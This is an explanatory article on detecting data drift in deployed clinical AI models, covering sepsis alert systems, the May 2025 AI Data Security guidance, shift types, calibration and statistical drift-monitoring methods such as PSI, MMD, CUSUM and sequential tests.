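# Catching data drift in clinical AI before it affects patients

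## Data drift in clinical AI and why security agencies warn of it

Data drift occurs when the data a deployed machine-learning model receives comes to differ over time from the data used to build or validate it. Clinical models are trained on the records of past patients, but hospitals later adopt new laboratory tests, replace scanners and record systems, improve treatments, and see different patients. Models often still perform well after such changes. A change that makes a model's errors more frequent or more serious is a harmful shift. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies listed data drift among the main risks to AI data security. For healthcare, they advised continuously monitoring a model's performance and directly analyzing its inputs.

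### From a changed input to a patient

Sepsis, a dysregulated response to infection, kills about 11 million people a year, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a model that two emergency departments in San Diego began using in December 2022. Every hour, software pulls each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications from the electronic record. The model uses them to score the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. If the score exceeds a fixed threshold, an alert appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart. The nurse can respond that no infection is suspected, that treatment is under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately. The doctor decides whether to give antibiotics.

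The team set the threshold to catch 80% of septic patients, and at that setting about one alert in five is correct. In the first five months, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital, compared with 11.4% in a statistical projection for the same period without alerts. There was no randomised control group, so other causes may explain part of the difference, but it gives some idea of what a hospital could lose if such a model stopped working without anyone noticing.

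*The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a protocol for a literature review, gives the example of a model that has learned to link a doctor's order for a lactate test with sepsis. If a new hospital policy leads doctors to order the test for far more patients, the order becomes a much weaker sign of sepsis. The model then gives higher scores to patients who do not have sepsis, and nurses receive alerts for those who cross the threshold. Some of these patients may get antibiotics they do not need, and after enough false alarms a nurse may dismiss a true one. A change that lowers scores is harder to notice, because a septic patient who stays below the threshold triggers no alert for anyone to question.

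This kind of dependence on hospital habits is not rare. In their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues cite an analysis in which the timing of a laboratory test order mattered more to a predictive model than the test result for up to 86% of tests.

Staff can intervene at several points. Someone who knows of the new lactate policy can warn the people who maintain the model before it takes effect. COMPOSER returns "indeterminate" when a patient's data differ too much from its training data, and the San Diego team also keeps a dashboard that compares the median of every input with limits drawn from the training data. Both are forms of input monitoring, which can be done without knowing patients' outcomes. The dashboard could still miss the lactate change, because it tracks median results and not how often the test is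 done. Testing more healthy people moves the median towards normal, probably well inside the limits. A hospital can also watch the distribution of scores or count the alerts, which is called output monitoring. Performance monitoring compares predictions with what turned out to be true. Boussina and colleagues do this every two weeks and retrain the model if performance falls below preset levels.

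### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians write X for a model's inputs and Y for the outcome it predicts. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* (Leung, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation to distinguish three changes that call for different responses.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Leung and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a wearable glucose sensor, whether a person with type 1 diabetes would have dangerously low blood sugar within the hour. After allowing for sample size, inputs from periods when users' glucose swung widely differed more from the training data than inputs from any other behaviour pattern in the study. Yet the model caught a larger share of the coming lows in those periods than at baseline.

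**Prevalence shift** is a change in how common the outcome is, P(Y). The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to rank more than five million patients by their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days, and several of its operations treat the top tenth as high-risk. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, found that the share of patients with the outcome fell from 3.8% in 2017 to 3.0% in 2021. The algorithm caught about 48% of outcomes in both years. If it flags 100 of every 1,000 patients, about 18 of those flagged had the outcome in 2017 (48% of 38) and 14 in 2021 (48% of 30). This calculation reproduces nearly all of the measured fall in positive predictive value, from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant 18,288 more false positives. Nineteen inputs had also shifted, but retraining the algorithm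 without the suspect inputs did not reduce the drift.

**Concept drift** is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs, so the same readings come to indicate a different risk. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis model made by Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic records, because of spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) attributes the failure to Covid-19, which had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That is probably right, though the kinds of shift are hard to distinguish in practice. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) reports that the share of patients triggering the model's alerts each day rose from 9% three weeks before a hospital's first Covid-19 case to 21% three weeks after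 it. But hospitals had also cancelled elective surgery, which left them with sicker patients, and the study did not measure whether the alerts were correct.

### Outcome labels, ranking and calibration

A hospital needs outcome labels to know whether a model has got worse. These are the confirmed diagnoses or events against which it scores predictions. The label delay, the time between a prediction and its label, is 90 days for the veterans' algorithm. In the San Diego study, a patient counted as septic only with signs of organ dysfunction, a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, so a septic label took at least four days to confirm. Small numbers of cases add to the wait. The two departments saw 1,152 septic patients in 145 days, or about 110 a fortnight. With 110 cases, the sampling error on a sensitivity of 80% is roughly seven percentage points either way, so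 a real fall to 75% could look like chance in any one fortnightly check.

Labels also depend on what clinicians do. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's model, which 731 US hospitals were using by August 2025. Their label required only two doses of antibiotics, and it left out any septic patient whom clinicians did not both culture and treat. They also warn that an alert may prompt the cultures and antibiotics that later count as sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

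When outcome labels are available, analysts usually report discrimination first, as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two septic patients score 0.7 and 0.4, and three patients without sepsis score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The septic patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If an upstream change then halves every score, the patients' order and the AUROC stay the same, but at an alert threshold of 0.3 the model now catches one septic patient instead of two.

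Leung and colleagues added 20 mg/dL to every glucose reading to imitate a badly calibrated sensor. The AUROC showed no notable drop, but the model caught a significantly smaller share of upcoming glucose lows. The inputs had moved only about half as far from the training data as in the harmless case of wide glucose swings, so the size of an input change was a poor guide to how dangerous it was.

A fixed threshold also does not carry over from one set of patients to another. In the study of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, the score needed to catch 60% of septic patients was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

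Calibration concerns the size of the predicted risks: whether, among patients given a 10% risk, about 10% go on to have the event. A common summary fits a line on the scale of log odds, where the log odds of a risk p is log(p/(1−p)):

log odds of the observed rate = intercept + slope × log odds of the predicted risk

An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 are ideal. If groups with predicted risks of 10% and 20% have event rates of 20% and 36%, the slope is 1 but the intercept is about 0.8, and the model underestimates everyone's risk. If groups with predicted risks of 10% and 90% have event rates of 25% and 75%, the intercept is 0 but the slope is 0.5, which means the predictions are too extreme. In both cases the higher-risk group still ranks higher, so the AUROC may not show the problem.

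In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) express the effect of drift in numbers of patients. They trained a sepsis model on intensive care records from 2008–2010 at a Boston hospital and applied it to patients from 2017–2019, where its AUROC was 0.09 lower than that of a model trained on the later period. For every 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the original test results would lead someone to expect 4 missed cases and 25 false alarms, but the older model gave 5 missed cases and 32 false alarms in the later period.

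### The May 2025 guidance

The agencies published their guidance, *AI Data Security*, on 22 May 2025. NSA (2025) lists its partners as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is mainly for owners of defence and national security systems, but the American Hospital Association also recommended it to health care leaders. The full text, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also published, uses the US intelligence community's definition of data security as the ability to protect data from "unauthorized discovery, access, use, modification, and/or destruction".

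They then examine three risks. The first is the data supply chain, because organisations build on third-party data and models that may contain errors or have been tampered with. The second is maliciously modified data, which includes data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model's training data. The third is data drift, which they call "a natural and expected occurrence". It starts with small losses of performance, which can grow into large ones that are difficult to correct. They also give a rule for distinguishing drift from an attack by how abruptly the data change.

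The agencies name three possible causes of drift, each with a medical counterpart:

- **A change in the upstream data pipeline**, such as a switch from miles to kilometres. Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that deteriorated suddenly when the hospital changed its data management software, because the new system recorded identical measurements differently.
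- **Entirely new data elements**, such as a new type of malware. Covid-19 played that part for sepsis models.
- **A change in how inputs and outputs relate**, such as a company merger that alters normal patterns of data access. In medicine, older troponin tests were positive almost only after a heart attack, while newer, more sensitive ones are positive in a variety of conditions.

The agencies define drift as a change in the statistical properties of the input data, but this definition doesn't fully cover their third cause, concept drift, which can occur while the inputs look the same.

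The agencies do not set an interval for checking for drift and write that it depends on the system and its application. Their example of a high-stakes setting is healthcare, where they call early detection and mitigation of drift "critical prior to patient impact" and therefore consider it important to monitor performance continuously and do additional analysis of the input data. They do not specify how early detection must be. The only source they cite for the passage is a study of chest X-rays by Kore and colleagues (2024).

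### Security problem or ordinary maintenance?

Drift can happen without an attacker, so a definition that depends on the word "unauthorized" does not obviously cover it. Data integrity fits better. The agencies describe it in a footnote as how far people can trust data because of its origin and its conformance with rules and, for data in transit, how far it has not changed unexpectedly. A laboratory that switches units without warning breaks integrity in this sense, and the sepsis score is equally wrong whether a technician or an intruder made the switch. Integrity fits much less well when drift comes from an ageing population or a new virus, because every record may still be accurate and authentic.

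Many people who run clinical models would call all of this maintenance rather than security. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) sets out a full maintenance programme without mentioning an adversary. It recommends designing models that are less sensitive to change, planning for known changes, monitoring data and performance, and acting on users' complaints. The agencies' guidance partly supports this view. Most of its ten general practices, including encryption, digital signatures, access controls and secure deletion, guard against theft or tampering, and a result from a new troponin test would pass all of those checks.

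Still, treating drift as maintenance has not served patients especially well. Davis and colleagues write that maintenance has long relied by default on user complaints, which arrive after the model has begun to fail. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* reports that the US database of device-related adverse events has no way to record a covariate shift, because a change in inputs is not in itself an adverse event. Drift seems to be mostly a maintenance problem that overlaps with security when data change unexpectedly on their way to the model. The usefulness of the agencies' warning therefore depends less on whether drift is labeled maintenance or security than on whether their advice for healthcare is sound.

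That advice rests on three claims. The first is that performance monitoring alone is not enough, which label delay makes plausible, at least where patients could be harmed before the labels arrive. The second is that input monitoring adds something. This is true only if it detects harmful shifts that the other checks miss or catch late, without overwhelming staff with alarms about harmless ones, and the glucose experiments give reason to doubt that it does. The third is that higher stakes call for earlier detection, which is useful advice only if the harm avoided outweighs the extra false alarms and staff time.

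## Theory: what can be detected before outcomes are known

When a model scores a patient, the hospital has the inputs and the score, but the outcome label may be days or months away. Before the outcome is known, software can check a single patient's record before the model runs, or compare data from a group of recent patients with earlier data used as a reference. These checks catch different faults, and some harmful shifts go undetected by both.

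### Checks on one patient's data

Rules can catch some data errors before anyone relies on a model's score, because each rule needs only one patient's data. Suppose a laboratory sends a glucose result of 5.5 to a model that expects milligrams per decilitre. The result is normal in millimoles per litre, the unit British laboratories use, but hardly any living patient has a glucose of 5.5 mg/dL. A rule that rejects any glucose below 10 mg/dL would stop the prediction and show staff the reason. Similar rules can check that each result has the expected unit, that no required value is missing and that no value is stale, such as yesterday's lactate in a model built on results less than six hours old.

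In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) distinguish the "hard failure" that a single abnormal input can cause from the "soft failure" of gradual drift. They define an anomaly as an input outside the support of the training distribution, meaning the range of patients the training data covered. They warn that one extreme laboratory result or unreadable image can lead to a confident wrong prediction. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) trace wrong formats, missing values and corrupted data to missing input constraints or pipeline bugs, which an engineer can fix without knowing any outcomes.

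Range rules catch a wrong value only when it looks impossible. If a new scale records weight in pounds but the system reads it as kilograms, a 150-pound man is listed at 150 kilograms, which is high but plausible. Readings from the glucose sensor that read 20 mg/dL too high would also pass. Comparing groups of patients can reveal errors that can't be detected in any single record. For example, an average weight of 150 kilograms across a whole ward would be suspicious.

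### Tests on a batch of patients

Guan and colleagues describe the general form of these comparisons. Software computes the discrepancy between data from a window of recent patients and the reference data, and raises an alarm if the discrepancy exceeds a preset threshold. The alarm can come only after the model has scored the patients in the window. A hospital that scores 50 patients a day and tests them in batches of 200 waits four days for each result.

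The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, measures the discrepancy for one input at a time. An analyst sorts the reference values into bins, usually ten with equal numbers of patients, and counts how many current patients fall into each. If rᵢ is the share of reference patients in bin i and cᵢ the share of current patients, then:

PSI = Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(cᵢ / rᵢ)

If four age bands each held 25% of the reference patients and now hold 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the four PSI terms are about 0.14, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.07. They add up to 0.23, which is above the usual industry threshold of 0.2 and would raise an alarm. PSI treats inputs separately, so it does not detect a change in how they combine. For example, if fast heart rates used to accompany low blood pressure and no longer do, both inputs can keep the same distribution and the same PSI.

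Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the inputs at once. It starts from a kernel, a formula for how similar two patients are. The common Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical patients and falls towards 0 as they grow further apart, at a rate that depends on a chosen width σ:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

MMD² = average similarity within the reference group + average similarity within the current group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

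If all three averages are 0.6, MMD² is zero. If the average similarity between the groups falls to 0.5 and the other two stay the same, MMD² rises to 0.2. A permutation test shows whether chance could explain such a value. The software pools the two groups, shuffles the labels "reference" and "current", and recalculates MMD², repeating this, for example, 999 times. If 12 of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends MMD for data with many inputs, provided the kernel suits the data.

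Black-box shift detection is a form of output monitoring. It runs the model on both groups and compares the two sets of outputs, often with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This means comparing one score instead of dozens of inputs, and the score responds most to the inputs the model relies on.

Monitoring a model's outputs has a firm justification when only the prevalence of a disease has changed, so that patients with the disease look as they did before and so do patients without it. Suppose a simple model flags everyone with a high lactate, which catches 80% of septic patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 10% of patients have sepsis, the model flags 0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 17% of all patients. If it later flags 24%, the same equation gives a new prevalence of 20% without waiting for diagnoses. *Sequential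 changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses the same assumption to detect a change quickly as unlabelled data arrive. The equation gives the wrong prevalence if the share of septic patients caught or the share of other patients wrongly flagged has also changed. Outputs can also stay the same while the model's internal representation of its inputs changes.

Small, lasting changes are easy to miss in separate batches, and the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds them up. Let z be a day's value of some measure, such as the average score, expressed as the number of standard deviations above its reference mean. The chart keeps a running total S:

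S today = max(0, S yesterday + z today − k)

The allowance k, often 0.5, absorbs ordinary variation, and the chart gives an alarm when S passes a limit h, often 5. If z is 1.5, 1.9, 0.2, 1.8, 1.9 and 1.0 on six successive days, S is 1.0, 2.4, 2.1, 3.4, 4.8 and 5.3, so the alarm comes on the sixth day although no single day was very unusual. For independent, normally distributed values, a lasting rise of one standard deviation takes about 10 days to detect on average, compared with about 44 if the alarm requires a single day above three standard deviations. With no change, the CUSUM chart gives a false alarm about once in 900 days. A second chart, run in the opposite direction, detects falls.

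### A change that leaves the inputs alone

All of these methods use only the model's inputs or a score the model calculates from them. Suppose a model predicts that 800 of 1,000 hospital patients each have a 5% risk of dying there and the other 200 each have a 30% risk. The predictions are accurate, and 100 patients die. The hospital then adopts a treatment that halves the death rate for every kind of patient, and the model's inputs don't include it. The next 1,000 patients have the same mix of ages, vital signs and laboratory results, so the model again predicts 5% for 800 and 30% for 200, but only 50 die.

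Here P(X) is fixed and P(Y|X) has halved, which is pure concept drift. PSI and MMD differ from zero only by sampling noise, the distribution of scores is unchanged, and the CUSUM chart stays near zero. A larger sample or a better test would not help, because there is no difference to find. The model now predicts twice as many deaths as occur. Once outcome labels arrive, the AUROC barely shows the problem, falling from 0.72 to 0.71.

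A change in the other direction is more dangerous. If a resistant infection doubled the death rate for every kind of patient, the model would still predict a 5% risk for patients whose true risk had risen to 10%, and the inputs would again look normal.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this principle on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. Altering the outcomes while leaving the inputs as they were produced no change, in any time window, in any of the four label-free monitors, which covered inputs, scores and the model's confidence. The result would be the same in a hospital, because these monitors don't use outcomes in their calculations.

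In practice, a change often affects the model's inputs too. A new treatment may alter later laboratory results, shorten stays or appear in the medication list. Input monitoring can detect these indirect signs of the change, but not the change itself.

### Estimating performance without labels

A more ambitious aim is to estimate a model's accuracy on new patients from their inputs alone. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves when this is possible. Suppose an analyst knows exactly the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes for the old patients and the distribution of inputs for the new ones. The analyst can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new patients if and only if this knowledge, combined with some assumption about the shift, leaves just one possible P(Y|X) (the probability of each outcome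 given the inputs) for those patients. Therefore, no single method works for every kind of shift.

For example, the lactate model now flags 240 of every 1,000 patients, up from 170. At least three explanations fit the observed inputs exactly, and each implies a different number of errors.

| What happened, per 1,000 patients | Correct alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
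| Reference period | 80 | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Sepsis became twice as common | 160 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| More patients have high lactate, with the same risk at each lactate level | 113 | 127 | 18 | 145 |
| A new drug raises lactate in patients without sepsis | 80 | 160 | 20 | 180 |

To estimate the new error counts, the analyst must assume what kind of shift occurred. Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) is unchanged, so the analyst can reweight the reference patients to match the new mix. Weighting patients with high lactate by 24/17 and the others by 76/83 turns the old counts of 90 false alerts and 20 missed cases into estimates of 127 and 18. Reweighting also requires every kind of new patient to appear in the reference data. If only the prevalence has changed, the analyst reweights by diagnosis instead. Garg and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to show that a method that is right under one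 assumption is wrong under the other, and the analyst cannot tell from the inputs which assumption holds.

Average thresholded confidence, the method proposed in the same paper, relies instead on errors continuing to go with low confidence. If a model is wrong on 11% of reference patients, the analyst finds the confidence level that 11% of those patients fall below. If 15% of new patients fall below the same level, the estimated error rate is 15%. On a range of image and language benchmarks, the method's estimates of model accuracy were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. But in the example of the new treatment, the model's confidence would not change, so the estimate would not change either.

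So label-free estimates can be useful when there is an outside reason to believe the assumption, such as a merger that brought in older patients while treatment stayed the same. Without such a reason, a reassuring estimate is weak evidence that the model still works.

### False alarms

Monitoring software can also raise an alarm when nothing important has changed. If it tested each of a model's 48 inputs once a day at the 5% significance level, and none had drifted, it would raise an average of 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 false alarms a day, or 72 in a 30-day month. If the inputs were also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on any day would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, about 91%.

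The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Testing each input at 0.05/48, or about 0.001, limits the daily chance of any false alarm to 5%, which still allows about 18 days with false alarms a year. The correction also makes the tests less sensitive. In a batch of 200 patients compared with a much larger reference set, the smallest change in an input's average that triggers an alarm rises from 0.14 to 0.23 standard deviations.

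Another problem is that, in large batches, tests can detect differences too small to matter. With 10,000 patients, a change of 0.02 standard deviations is statistically significant at the 5% level. For age, with a standard deviation of 18 years, that is about four months. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice. A p-value measures how surprising a difference would be if nothing had changed, not whether patients are worse off. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose separate tests for clinical AI, one for whether the data have changed and one for whether performance has fallen by more than a margin chosen on clinical grounds.

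Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms over simulated 30-day periods, using US census records with 14 inputs. Each day's batch came from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. PSI, with ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, gave these results, averaged over five runs:

| Patients or records per batch | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
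| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 or more | 0.0 |

Sampling noise explains much of this. With ten bins and a large reference set, the average PSI without any drift is roughly 9 divided by the batch size. That is 0.045 for a batch of 200 and 0.18 for a batch of 50, which is almost at the threshold. A small intensive care unit that used the industry threshold could have an alarm every day.

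The KS test and MMD gave false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 on average, but MMD gave few because it was too insensitive. When Singh gradually raised all patients' ages by up to 20 years, the KS test gave an alarm on 90% of the days in the drift period and MMD on none. With the default kernel, a change in one of the 14 inputs apparently altered the overall similarity too little to trigger an alarm.

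The study is less informative about the Bonferroni correction. Its text reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but its detailed tables give identical counts with and without it. The supposedly uncorrected KS test also had far fewer false alarms than 14 tests at the 5% level should produce, perhaps because the software had already corrected for the number of inputs.

Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, even when only one measure is monitored. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a stream of data with a known, constant average and calculated a standard confidence bound with a 10% error rate. At any one sample size fixed in advance, the bound was wrong about 10% of the time. When they rechecked it as data accumulated, the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon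 passed 10%. Dividing the 10% among the checks keeps the overall error rate within that limit, but it widens the bounds, so real changes take longer to detect.

### Sequential tests for harmful shift

The main contribution of Podkopaev and Ramdas is a test that allows continuous checking and responds to a rise in the model's errors, whatever has happened to its inputs. It works as follows:

1. From labelled reference data, calculate an upper bound U on the model's usual error rate.
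2. Choose a tolerance, the increase in errors that is small enough to ignore.
3. As labels arrive, update a lower bound L on the average error rate since deployment. L comes from a confidence sequence, a set of bounds that hold at all times together with a stated probability.
4. Raise an alarm if L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

If the average error rate never rises beyond the tolerance, the probability that the test ever gives a false alarm is at most δ, which the user chooses. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including a gradual one, but it requires independent observations and an error measure with fixed limits, such as whether each prediction is right or wrong. In experiments with corrupted images, the test usually raised no alarm for distortions that looked severe to people but had little effect on the model's performance.

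The guarantee covers false alarms, not how quickly a real rise in errors is detected. Suppose the usual error rate is 10%, its upper bound is 12.5% and the tolerance is five percentage points. An alarm then requires L to exceed 17.5%, so a lasting rise in the error rate to 17% would probably never trigger one. Averaging since deployment also delays detection of a late change. If the error rate is 10% for the first 1,000 patients and 25% from then on, the average takes another 1,000 patients just to reach 17.5%.

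Starting a fresh test at every time point avoids the dilution but weakens the guarantee. False alarms will eventually occur, but the average time to the first is at least 1/δ observations. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that for a scheme of this general type, the expected detection delay is inversely related to the rise in the model's expected error, so the most harmful shifts are the quickest to detect.

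These tests still need outcome labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer. A second model predicts the missing labels, and a small set of true labels corrects its bias. Suppose the predicted labels put the clinical model's error rate at 12% among 1,000 unlabelled patients. Among 100 labelled patients, the predicted labels put it at 11%, but the true rate is 15%. The method adds this four-point difference to the 12% and estimates 16%. The estimate is right on average however poor the predictions are, and the limit on false alarms still holds.

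The method requires the labelled patients to be a random sample from the same period as the unlabelled ones. This is a problem for hospitals because labels that arrive early often belong to unusual patients, such as those who died quickly or whom doctors suspected of having sepsis. If a true label takes 90 days, the hospital still has to wait 90 days to use the method. It is most useful where a specialist can review a few randomly chosen recent cases, for instance by rereading scans.

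*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses labels differently, to detect a change faster and suggest its cause. For each new patient, it calculates how far the prediction was from the outcome and ranks that error among the errors in the reference data. This gives a p-value, which is small if the error is unusually large. The method then treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing unexpected has changed. For example, a bet on large errors multiplies the money held by 1.4 when p is 0.1 and by 0.6 when p is 0.9. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches c times its starting amount is at most 1/c. An alarm set to go off at 100 times the starting amount therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false. Fourteen patients in a row with p-values of 0.1 would set it off.

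Before it places these bets, WATCH adjusts for mild covariate shift by reweighting the reference patients. A separate monitor looks at the inputs alone. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical sepsis model:

- **Somewhat younger patients arrive.** The input monitor reacts, the reweighting succeeds, and there is no alarm.
- **Much older patients arrive than the training data covered.** Both monitors react, which points to a covariate shift too extreme to adjust for.
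- **A new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children.** The errors change while the inputs do not, which points to concept drift.

On data from a US survey of medical spending, WATCH needed an average of 116 labelled observations to detect a harmful change, compared with 537 for the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas at the same 1% false-alarm limit. But a concept drift that made patients easier to predict could also set off WATCH, because it tests whether the pattern of errors has changed in a way that its reweighting cannot explain, and it counts unusually small errors as evidence of change as well as large ones. The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that the reweighting is accurate. It requires another condition, on how new observations may depend on the order of past ones, which the first four versions of the paper left out. The fifth version gives a counterexample to the original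 theorem. The condition holds in the setting used for the experiments.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, detect harmful shifts without current labels. They train a second model on older labelled data to predict the size of the main model's error from the inputs. They then choose a cut-off that separates likely large errors from small ones, and trigger an alarm if the share of patients whose predicted error exceeds it rises too far. The second model can be fairly inaccurate as long as it mostly ranks the cases correctly.

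The limit on false alarms holds only if the share of patients whom the second model wrongly puts in the large-error group does not, on average, exceed its level in the reference data. Nobody can check this without labels. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that the condition always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in their experiments. Even when the limit holds, the method can miss some kinds of harmful shift entirely. After the new treatment in the earlier example, the second model would receive the same inputs and so predict the same errors as before.

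The results depend heavily on the kind of shift. In one set of experiments, the researchers removed certain groups from the training data and later reintroduced them, so the main model's weaknesses could be identified from the inputs. Across the datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. In a more natural test, they trained income models on census data from one US state in 2014 and applied them to other states and years. There, 2% of the alarms were false, but the method detected 48% of the harmful shifts. It could therefore reasonably supplement performance monitoring, but it misses too many harmful shifts to be a good replacement.

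### A simulation with delayed labels

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) study several of these problems together in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*. They trained a model on a survey of mental health among technology workers to predict whether a person had sought treatment. The most important input was whether mental health problems interfered with the person's work. They then built a statistical simulation of the survey in which they could change one relationship at a time.

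In the simulated scenario, people report as much interference with work as before but increasingly try to help themselves, so they become less likely to seek treatment. Over 20 steps, the simulation weakened the link between work interference and seeking treatment by up to 50% and left the distribution of the inputs unchanged. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. The fall became consistent once the link had weakened by about 35%, although this threshold ranged from 21% to 44% across repeated simulations.

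No label-free monitor gave a reliable alarm. The KS tests on the three most important inputs found nothing, and neither did a method that checks whether the inputs still fit their usual pattern of correlations. A measure of divergence, applied to all 22 inputs, crossed its alert threshold at 14 of the 21 points checked, but the inputs had not changed, so these alerts were sampling noise. They began when the link had weakened by only 5%, and they did not become more frequent in proportion to the damage. Staff could easily have learned to ignore them before precision fell.

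The researchers also tried performance monitoring, with an alarm whenever precision was more than five percentage points below its starting level. They assumed 300 predictions a day, so each step lasted about 1.7 days.

| Label delay | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | Step 6, about day 10 |
| One week | Step 10, about day 17 |
| One month | None within the simulation |
| One year | None within the simulation |

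The simulation covered only about 33 days of drift, so a monitor with a one-year delay could not have raised an alarm before it ended. If the same pattern continued, the first alarm would come around day 40 with a one-month delay and after a little more than a year with a one-year delay. Even with no delay, the alarm was unsteady, stopping after step 6 and returning at step 10. The five-point threshold was not far above the sampling error in batches of 500.

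Lafrance and colleagues suggest using such simulations before deployment to find out which relationships a model's performance depends on most. They weakened the links behind the five most important inputs one at a time, and precision fell below 0.70 only when they weakened the link between treatment and interference with work. A hospital that had identified such a relationship in its own model could ask clinicians to report changes in it, and could review a random sample of the affected patients early instead of waiting for every label.

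## Experiments on medical images and past hospital records

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) is the study behind the agencies' advice on healthcare. It uses 239,235 chest X-rays from Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. Like most studies that compare ways of detecting drift, it uses stored data. Researchers can replay such data in the order it arrived, or create a shift by changing the mix of patients or altering the images. They know when the change began and already have the outcome labels, so they can check whether an alarm came in time and whether the model had got worse.

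### Chest X-rays before and during Covid-19

Kore and colleagues used a neural network that gives each X-ray a probability for each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia. Their outcome labels came from software that extracts findings from radiologists' written reports. They compared four ways of monitoring:

- **Performance monitoring** tracked the AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings.
- **Image monitoring** used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. The autoencoder reduced each X-ray to 512 numbers, and an MMD test compared recent X-rays with earlier ones.
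- **Output monitoring** applied the same test to the model's 14 probabilities.
- **Combined monitoring** joined the 512 image numbers and the 14 probabilities into one list and tested that.

Covid-19 caused a natural drift in the X-ray data. From March 2020, many more X-rays showed cloudy patches in both lungs, which had been uncommon, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses. To replay this change, the researchers repeatedly compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, leaving a 30-day gap between the two. When a period had too few X-rays, the researchers extended it until they had enough images.

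The average AUROC stayed roughly level throughout. The combined test detected both the arrival of Covid-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for data drift, and these results support that. But a hospital mainly needs to know whether data drift is a good proxy for a loss of performance. Here the model apparently still ranked patients about as well as before, so the test detected a change that did no measured harm.

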